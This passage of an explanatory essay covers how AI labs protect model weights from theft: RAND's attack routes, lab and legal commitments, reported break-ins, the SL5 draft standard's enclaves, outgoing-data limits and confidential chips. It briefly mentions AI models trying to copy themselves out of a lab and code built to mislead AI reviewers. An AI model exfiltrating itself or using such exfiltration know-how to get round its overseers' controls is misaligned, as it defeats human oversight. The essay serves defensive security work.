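The dependence on outside providers had already drawn criticism. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that a lab's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies. The post counts spies at Anthropic's own cloud providers among these, and argues that Anthropic probably could not stop them. The argument is sound for any copy that a provider's staff could read. Confidential computing weakens the argument because the hardware is supposed to keep the machine's operator out, but the lab then has to trust the chip maker and all the software inside the protected environment.

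### Promises from other labs

Most large AI developers have made some written commitment to protect their weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that 11 companies' policies cover the subject. These commitments vary a lot in precision.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's scale. They recommend roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyber or biological attacks, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations are for the whole field and don't show what level Google has reached, and the December ratings covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, also ties stronger security to more dangerous capabilities, but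 it describes good practices and doesn't commit the company to a RAND level.

Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should have to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that the company recommends RAND's level 4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. By its own account, Anthropic doesn't yet have the level of security it recommends to the industry.

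*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how Hacktron, a security start-up, broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking control of two employees' accounts. According to the Tom's Hardware report that Harjas cites, the team used Claude tools, reached OpenAI's internal code and left a harmless proposed change as proof.

Someone who can read a lab's code can't necessarily reach its weights, which should require further permissions. But the code would help an attacker look for flaws in the lab's private software, which normally has an advantage over open-source software because outsiders can't read it. A start-up also has far fewer people and much less money than the state operations in RAND's fourth class.

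### How much of the threat runs through software

RAND identified 38 distinct routes by which someone could steal weights, in nine categories. Software flaws are central to some of these categories and irrelevant to others:

| RAND's category | What it includes | What AI auditing can do |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Known flaws and zero-days | Reduce it directly |
| Undermining access control | Flaws in login and encryption software, stolen secret keys | Find the flaws, but not recover a stolen key |
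| AI-specific routes | Flaws in the ML stack, sabotaged ML components, distillation | Find flaws in the stack, but not stop distillation |
| Bypassing the security system | Wrong settings, forgotten copies of the weights | Help in part, if the auditor can examine the live systems |
| Supply chain | Compromised software, equipment or vendors | Help in part, where the lab can inspect the product |
| Compromising credentials | Stolen passwords, deceived staff | Very little |
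| Difficult access to data or networks | Wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment | Very little |
| Physical access | Entry to offices and data centres | Nothing |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, planted employees | Nothing |

AI auditing can thus help a lot with three of the categories, though only in part for two of them. It helps somewhat with wrong settings and suppliers, and hardly at all with the remaining four. The share of the risk it addresses may not be a third, because the categories aren't equally likely to lead to a theft. Most of the risk would come from people at a lab with excellent software but careless hiring, and from software flaws at a lab with the opposite problem.

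RAND also estimated how feasible each route is for each of its five classes of attacker. The ratings are expert judgements, and they differ between classes largely because the attackers' resources differ. An amateur can try a flaw that the victim never patched, or a password that has already leaked. Finding new flaws, compromising a supplier or getting an agent hired takes more money and patience, and only a state could realistically seize a data centre by force. A lab that wants to stop amateurs can concentrate on patches and passwords, but one that wants to stop a state's top-priority operation has to consider almost every route.

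A simple calculation shows how the other routes limit what auditing can achieve. Suppose that an attacker has a chance s of getting the weights through software flaws and a separate chance r of getting them in some other way. The overall chance of theft is

1 − (1 − s) × (1 − r)

If the chance of theft through software (s) and the chance through other routes (r) are both 50%, the overall risk is 75%. An excellent audit that cuts s to 5% lowers the total only to about 53%. If the lab had already reduced r to 10%, the same audit would lower the total from 55% to about 15%. Auditing therefore reduces the total risk much more at a lab that has also reduced the risks from its people, suppliers and buildings. These figures are illustrative, and they don't account for an attacker who is blocked from the software route probably putting more effort into the others.

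The calculation understates the value of auditing in one respect, because it treats the routes as separate when many break-ins combine them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The incident would fall partly under each of suppliers, insiders and credentials in RAND's scheme, but it depended on a software flaw that an audit might have found.

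Audits also help after an attacker has got in by other means. A bribed junior employee or a stolen password often provides only limited access, and the attacker may be unable to get from that account to the weights if the drivers, containers and cluster manager have no usable flaws. Auditing can therefore limit the damage from several categories of attack that it can't prevent, though not when the bribed employee already has permission to read the weights.

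### Has a state already stolen frontier weights?

No state is publicly known to have stolen a leading closed model's weights. In the April incident, the contractors used Anthropic's models but took no weights. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models became known because the files spread openly, which a spy agency would avoid.

The best-known espionage case involved secrets about Google's AI chips and data centre software rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, copied confidential files to a personal account for about a year while secretly working with Chinese companies. In January 2026 a US jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He used access he already had as an employee, so better software would probably not have stopped him.

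How much the lack of reports proves depends on how likely a theft would have been to become public. Call that probability q, and suppose that someone initially thinks there is a probability t that a theft has occurred. If no theft has come to light, the probability falls to

t × (1 − q) / (1 − t × q)

If t is 20% and q is 90%, the probability drops to about 2%. If q is only 20%, it drops to just under 17%, so the silence barely changes the estimate.

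Criminals would want to sell the model, demand a ransom or show off, so q is probably high for their thefts. It is probably low for thefts by states, which could run the model in secret for their own research and cyber operations. RAND's interviews suggest that most top-end state attacks stay secret. The lab may not notice the theft. The Next Web reports that the contractors' access stayed open for several weeks and that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, although it then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Governments that detect a theft may also keep it secret; the House committee's report on Chinese models, for example, has a classified annex.

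The lack of public reports is therefore decent evidence that criminals haven't stolen a frontier model, but weak evidence that states haven't. That doesn't make a secret theft likely, because copying the weights unnoticed is hard and China's AI companies have been able to use distillation, which is easier.

### What the law requires

A few laws now address the security of weights, but they largely let labs choose their own standard. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under a voluntary code of practice for meeting this requirement, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, each company has to state which attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The code also requires companies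 to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. But it requires them to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might never have to report that a state had quietly copied a model and used it for research. The EU code is stricter on this point, but its reports go to a regulator, not the public. Neither sets one of RAND's levels as a minimum.

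Proposals in the United States would add to these duties. In its June 2026 framework for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) asked for rules requiring developers to publish a safety framework, test results, and a risk report at least every six months, but wrote that transparency alone is not sufficient. For example, the public learned from the August report that certain state attackers are out of scope, but publishing this didn't make the weights any safer. The House committee recommended sharing information about threats, strengthening defences, and penalising those who extract capabilities illicitly.

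A legal minimum would be most useful where a lab's own incentives are weak. A lab whose model is stolen loses its technical lead, but much of the harm could fall on other people, such as the victims of attacks carried out with the model. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on prevention. This is a better argument for Neuberger's view than the size of the labs' present budgets. But a good rule is hard to write, since a law may soon be out of date if it demands specific controls and may change very little if it only demands "adequate" security.

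### A national effort to reach level 5

Some people want the US government to help build the security labs need instead of just requiring it. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which calls for a national effort to protect frontier models against the most capable states. RAND had argued the year before that if AI advanced quickly, adequate protection could require investment to begin immediately. Rosen also wants more government involvement. Mehta reports that Rosen thinks labs would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, neither of which they can buy.

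The main objection to this much security is that it slows research. According to Mehta, Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening controls on suppliers and restricting what employees can access. Researchers on an isolated network can't freely download new software or open models, and an engineer who needs two approvals to inspect a checkpoint will run fewer experiments. A lab that adopts these measures alone may fall behind one that doesn't. The measures may also achieve little, since a thief could steal a similar model from a careless competitor.

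Harjas answers the objection by arguing that a lead over China, which US labs often cite as their reason for moving fast, is worth little if China can copy the result. On this view, America gains nothing by building more advanced models until its labs can keep out a state's hackers. The argument is persuasive for the most valuable models, especially ones that could do AI research themselves. It is weaker as a general rule, because a stolen model soon becomes outdated if the lab keeps improving its own and the thief lacks the chips to run the copy at scale. Harjas also assumes that a state could steal the weights easily, which the Hacktron break-in makes more plausible but does not demonstrate.

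A shared requirement or a publicly funded programme would reduce the competitive disadvantage, since every US lab would slow down together, but it would not affect developers in other countries.

The measures also differ in how much they slow research. AI auditing needs computing power, and engineers to fix what it finds, but researchers can keep using their usual tools. Isolation and restricted access cause most of the slowdown, and they are also the main protection against recruited employees and compromised suppliers. A lab that wants to avoid delays will therefore be tempted to spend heavily on audits and put off the measures that address the rest of RAND's list.

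## What protects weights when a flaw goes unfound?

Audits will miss some flaws, and a state's specialists may find one before the lab does. A lab therefore needs defences that still work after an intruder gets in. For example, a limit on outgoing data can keep an intruder who can read the weights from sending them out. A well-designed chip can keep its memory secret even when the intruder controls the computer it is plugged into.

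The most detailed public plan for such defences comes from the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give a first draft of what a lab would need to reach RAND's highest security level. They plan for RAND's OC5 attacker (about 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion), backed by access that a state has built up over decades. They also worry about AI models that try to copy themselves out of the lab. Many of the same barriers would help against that, but the draft has no measures specifically for it.

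The draft is mainly meant for a lab that is close to automating AI research. That lab's best model would be worth more doing research inside the company than answering customers, so the lab could accept keeping it off the internet. The whole design depends on this, because the draft bans every outside network connection, which rules out a public service.

The task force wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and leaves most ordinary controls to later versions. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but that doesn't commit either company to adopting the result.

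### Enclaves inside an isolated network

The draft describes one protected area inside another. The outer area is an air-gapped network, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. It can include several offices and data centres. Traffic between these sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one company's device doesn't expose the data.

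This network contains the weight enclaves, small isolated systems that are the only ones allowed to hold the protected weights in usable form. Training, answering requests and studying a model's internal workings happen in an enclave because they need direct access to the weights, while other work happens outside.

An enclave runs only programs that the lab has approved, whereas an ordinary server runs almost any program unless something blocks it. The lab tests and cryptographically signs each program, and the AI chips check the signature before running it. This makes remote code execution less useful to an intruder, whose own program has no valid signature. But an intruder could still use a memory error to make an approved program misbehave, without installing a new one. Approving a program that runs arbitrary scripts would also defeat much of the purpose of these checks, which is a good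 reason for the draft's ban on interactive coding tools in enclaves.

Thiergart and colleagues still want automated research to move quickly. A model in an enclave can design an experiment and send out the code, which can run on confined machines in the wider network without full human review first. A mistake might ruin the experiment or expose its results, but the machine running it has no weights to steal.

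The draft also covers ways to steal weights that no software audit would prevent. Each enclave is in a single building, in an area built to standards that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle secrets. Only people who have passed the strictest of five levels of vetting may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed.

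### How long a theft would take

An enclave must send out at least the model's answers, so the draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The limit works even if nobody notices the intruder, which makes it the last barrier if the others fail.

The time needed to copy a model out is its size divided by the permitted transfer rate. One terabyte takes about 11.6 days at one megabyte a second, and about 3.2 years at ten kilobytes a second. The table also covers the compressed MiniMax-M2.7, at about 110 gigabytes, and an uncompressed model with a trillion weights, at two terabytes.

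| Limit on outgoing data | 110 gigabytes | 1 terabyte | 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 31 hours | 11.6 days | 23 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 13 days | 116 days | 7.6 months |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 4 months | 3.2 years | 6.3 years |

After three years, a stolen model would probably be badly out of date. After 11.6 days, it would still be new, so a lab with the looser limit also has to detect the theft quickly. Because a thief can compress the weights, a lab that sets its limit by the size of its original files could be wrong by a factor of four or more.

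These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection. A thief who wants to hide among normal traffic might use only a tenth of it and take ten times as long. But a thief who had broken into ten enclaves holding the same model could copy a different tenth of the weights from each and finish ten times sooner, so a lab has to consider the combined limit of all its enclaves.

A low limit also restricts what the model can be used for. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a limit of ten kilobytes a second allows about 2,500 tokens a second. That might be enough for a research team that uses the model carefully. A public service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out about 46 megabytes a second, and a terabyte could leave at that rate in six hours. Data limits therefore protect a model used internally much better than one behind a popular product. Thiergart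 and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output the lab needs from it, and call for other controls where it isn't.

One proposal for getting more from a slow connection is for the enclave to remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or combine many results into a summary before sending them. Another is for the model to send out a short plan for an experiment and leave a weaker model outside to write the code.

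Some thefts involve very little data. An encryption key is often only 32 bytes long, so if an encrypted copy of the weights exists somewhere less secure, stealing the key could be enough. Under the draft, AI chips would keep such keys in a separate component that the host computer can't read. Research ideas also take up little data. RAND notes that they can leak through conversations or a visible screen, and says that improvements in algorithms are equivalent to roughly tripling effective computing power each year. A thief who learned the best of these ideas might not need the weights.

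Moving weights on a disk also gets around the limit. The draft requires any transfer too large for the connection to go on encrypted physical media. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the safety of these transfers depends on the keys and the people who carry the drives. The draft requires two people to authorise operations on weights, at least one of them from the group with the strictest vetting.

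### Anthropic's data limits

Anthropic already limits outgoing data, though in a weaker form. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits preliminary and more experimental than the company's other new controls. The long-term aim was a rate so low that even a thief who had compromised much of the company's systems could hardly finish copying the weights before someone noticed. Anthropic also reported that setting the limits made suspicious traffic easier to spot right away, because its engineers had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

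In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the limits make copying out "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. This is a more modest claim than the draft standard's, since slowing a thief down helps only if someone notices in time. The August report still listed the limits first among its controls, according to rud.is, but they may be among the six whose caveats Anthropic withheld. Outsiders don't know the actual rate, so they can't tell which row of the table is closest to Anthropic's situation. The company sells its models to the public, so the rate for its busiest systems can't be very low.

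Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, describes a plan to build a very small mock research environment with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections, partly to measure how much this setup would slow people down. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had run real workloads in prototypes and planned to put some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

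This is encouraging for inference, which requires little more than sending questions to a finished model and returning its answers. It is weaker evidence about training and research. Anthropic hasn't published the loss of productivity it measured, and it gave little attention to the physical security that the original plan also included.

Anthropic's other long-term project is a way to check that an answer came from a particular set of weights. It is mainly a defence against tampering, since answers from an altered model would fail the check. The company has built a prototype that runs on its live service. While developing it, the company also began signing all of its internal token traffic, which caught one harmless fault. The same idea might make a data limit more effective, because a thief who hid pieces of the weights in the model's answers would have to change those answers, which might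 make them fail the check.

### What isolation costs researchers

The ban on interactive coding would hinder people who study how models work internally. They often run a short piece of code, look at the result and decide what to try next. In an enclave, each new piece of code would have to be tested and signed before it could run. Some of this research is meant to make models safer, so the delay would slow safety work too. A lab could reduce the delay by approving a set of flexible tools in advance, but more flexible tools would also let an intruder do more.

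Training across several sites would be even harder. In ordinary training, each group of chips calculates how every weight should change, and the groups combine their results before the next step. With a trillion weights, each exchange could involve two terabytes, which would take 23 days at one megabyte a second. Normal training needs an exchange every few seconds or minutes. The draft also forbids direct network connections between enclaves.

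Thiergart and colleagues admit that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They speculate that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, might work with one exchange a day on physical disks. Otherwise a lab would have to fit each training run into one building, and might have to exclude chips at its other sites.

One of the draft's main open questions is whether this sacrifice is necessary. The task force doesn't know whether long-distance connections can withstand a state's attacks, even with several encryption devices in a row. It also doesn't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data. For now, it would hold all outside data in a separate area for screening, though it considers today's detection methods inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

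The draft also sets no figure for the data limit and leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A lab's own security chief would certify its facilities, and the task force isn't sure how much such a certificate would be worth. Version 0.1 is therefore more useful as a guide to what labs should start building than as a test they could pass or fail today.

### Chips that can shut out their host

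An intruder who controls a server's CPU can usually read the GPU's memory too. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. In a paper with the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), Anthropic distinguished two ways to provide this protection. The AI chip can protect itself, or a protected area on the CPU can extend its protection to the chip (Anthropic calls this "bridging").

The draft standard calls for chips that control which parts of their own memory the host can read, and even an administrator on the host can't override this. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip cuts off the host's access before it decrypts them and does its calculations, then encrypts anything secret before it restores access. It also encrypts its traffic with other chips and uses a key installed at the factory to prove its identity and show which firmware it is running. If all this works, an intruder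 who controls the host can stop the chip or give it bad work but can't read the weights.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's current Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU's protected area both to isolate their memory and to verify code. A flaw in the CPU's protection, or in the software running inside it, can therefore expose what is on the GPU. Vendors of commercial products of this kind also don't claim that they withstand physical attacks. That is a serious gap in a plan to stop a state from stealing weights, because a state might bribe a technician or tamper with equipment during delivery.

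Even a chip that shuts out its host usually lets the host control which operations run and in what order. Each operation may be harmless and properly signed, but a certain sequence of them could reveal secret data. The draft describes two possible remedies. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that treats the CPU as untrusted, the chip's firmware checks that tasks run in an approved sequence. The other remedy is to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. A lab could do that without the chip maker's help, but its software would become more complicated. It is unclear whether either method would be practical for ordinary training and inference.

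A more ambitious idea is the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device built to hold model weights. Banks already use similar devices for encryption keys. These use a key to sign or decrypt messages but never reveal it, and some erase it if anyone tries to open the case. A module for weights is much harder to build, because a key is tiny and needed only briefly, whereas a large model fills the memory of many chips, which read it constantly. The module would probably have to contain the chips, their memory, the connections between them and enough cooling to run them.

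In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields which areas of AI security mattered most. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and the secure weight module eighth. Neither was among the six most cost-effective areas, which fits the expense of designing new hardware. Chips also take years to develop, so a lab that wants these features by 2029 has to persuade chip makers to include them at the planning stage.

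### Safer languages

Labs can change software sooner than they can change chips. C and C++ allow memory errors, while memory-safe languages such as Rust reject most of them before the program runs or stop the program when one occurs. These errors made up most of the CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard, so switching languages can prevent many flaws without anyone finding each one.

Android shows that adopting memory-safe languages can work without rewriting all the existing code. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, as its developers wrote more new code in these languages. Most of the old code stayed in place and became safer as people fixed it.

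Of the inference server flaws, a safer language would probably have prevented the memory errors in Triton's media code. It would not have prevented the pickle flaws or the missing login checks, which can occur in any language. Drivers also need some code that bypasses Rust's protections, because they control hardware directly. A rewrite can introduce new mistakes, though the old program's tests will catch some of them.

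AI has made rewriting software less work, since a model can translate a component and run the tests itself. Under the draft standard, labs should also rebuild critical components themselves where they can't accept the risk from a supplier, and keep the source code and tests so they can maintain the result. Each lab decides which components are critical.

### What a proof covers

A machine-checked proof can rule out more kinds of mistake than a safer language can. Programmers state a property in a formal language, for example that a program never sends out more than a set number of bytes a day. They then write a mathematical proof that the property holds for every possible input, not just those someone has tested. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

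The best-known example of formally verified software in security is seL4, a small operating system kernel. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as their specification says. The work took about 20 person-years, including the development of methods and tools. At that rate, verifying a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years.

Such proofs now take much less work because AI models can write most of the argument. It matters little whether the model is trustworthy, since the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. People still have to read the specification carefully, because if it permits something dangerous, a program that does it can still be proved correct. For example, a proof that Ray accepted jobs exactly as its documentation described would not have made the exposed clusters any harder to take over.

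A proof also depends on assumptions about everything beneath the program. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of hand-written machine-level code worked correctly. It also assumed that devices with direct memory access, such as GPUs, were either switched off or trustworthy. Rowhammer violates an even more basic assumption, that memory keeps what a program wrote there. A proven program may also reveal secrets through how long it takes to run, unless the specification covers timing.

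Proofs are therefore most useful for small programs that enforce an important rule and rarely change. The program that applies the data limit is a good candidate, as are the programs that check signatures and read weights files. A full inference server is a poor candidate because every release brings hundreds of changes, any of which could invalidate part of the proof. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification ninth in importance, and one use they had in mind was preventing unauthorised copying of data.

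### Auditing the enclave

AI auditing is more effective on a small enclave than on a whole stack, partly because a lab can leave out features it doesn't need. SGLang's two most serious flaws of March 2026 affected only servers with an optional feature turned on. Other flaws involved video, or models downloaded from public repositories. An enclave that serves one text model doesn't need the code for any of this, and deleting that code removes all its flaws, including those nobody has found.

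Starting with fewer flaws can greatly reduce the attacker's chance. In the earlier worked example, the attacker still had a 63% chance against a layer that began with 100 flaws, even after an audit removed 90% of them. If the layer had begun with ten flaws, the same audit would have cut the chance to about 10%.

Under the signing rule, nothing runs in the enclave until the lab signs it, so the lab can have several models and a few engineers audit each change first. This is practical only if changes are small and infrequent. Thiergart and colleagues warn of code containing material designed to mislead AI reviewers, so a lab shouldn't sign a change only because one model approved it.

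Isolation slows repairs when a flaw turns up later, as it did for the financial company with isolated GPU servers, because someone has to test, sign and carry in each new version. A lab can prepare by rehearsing urgent updates, and the data limit gives it more time to install them.

Even a minimal enclave contains a lot of software. Training needs a full framework and libraries for splitting work among chips, so a training enclave will be much larger than one that only answers requests. Both need a GPU driver. Some of the chips' firmware is closed, and a lab's models can't audit it in the same way unless the manufacturer shares the source. The lab can still test what the hardware does. The draft calls for labs to test a sample of new chips to check that each one keeps the host out of its memory and rejects unsigned firmware.
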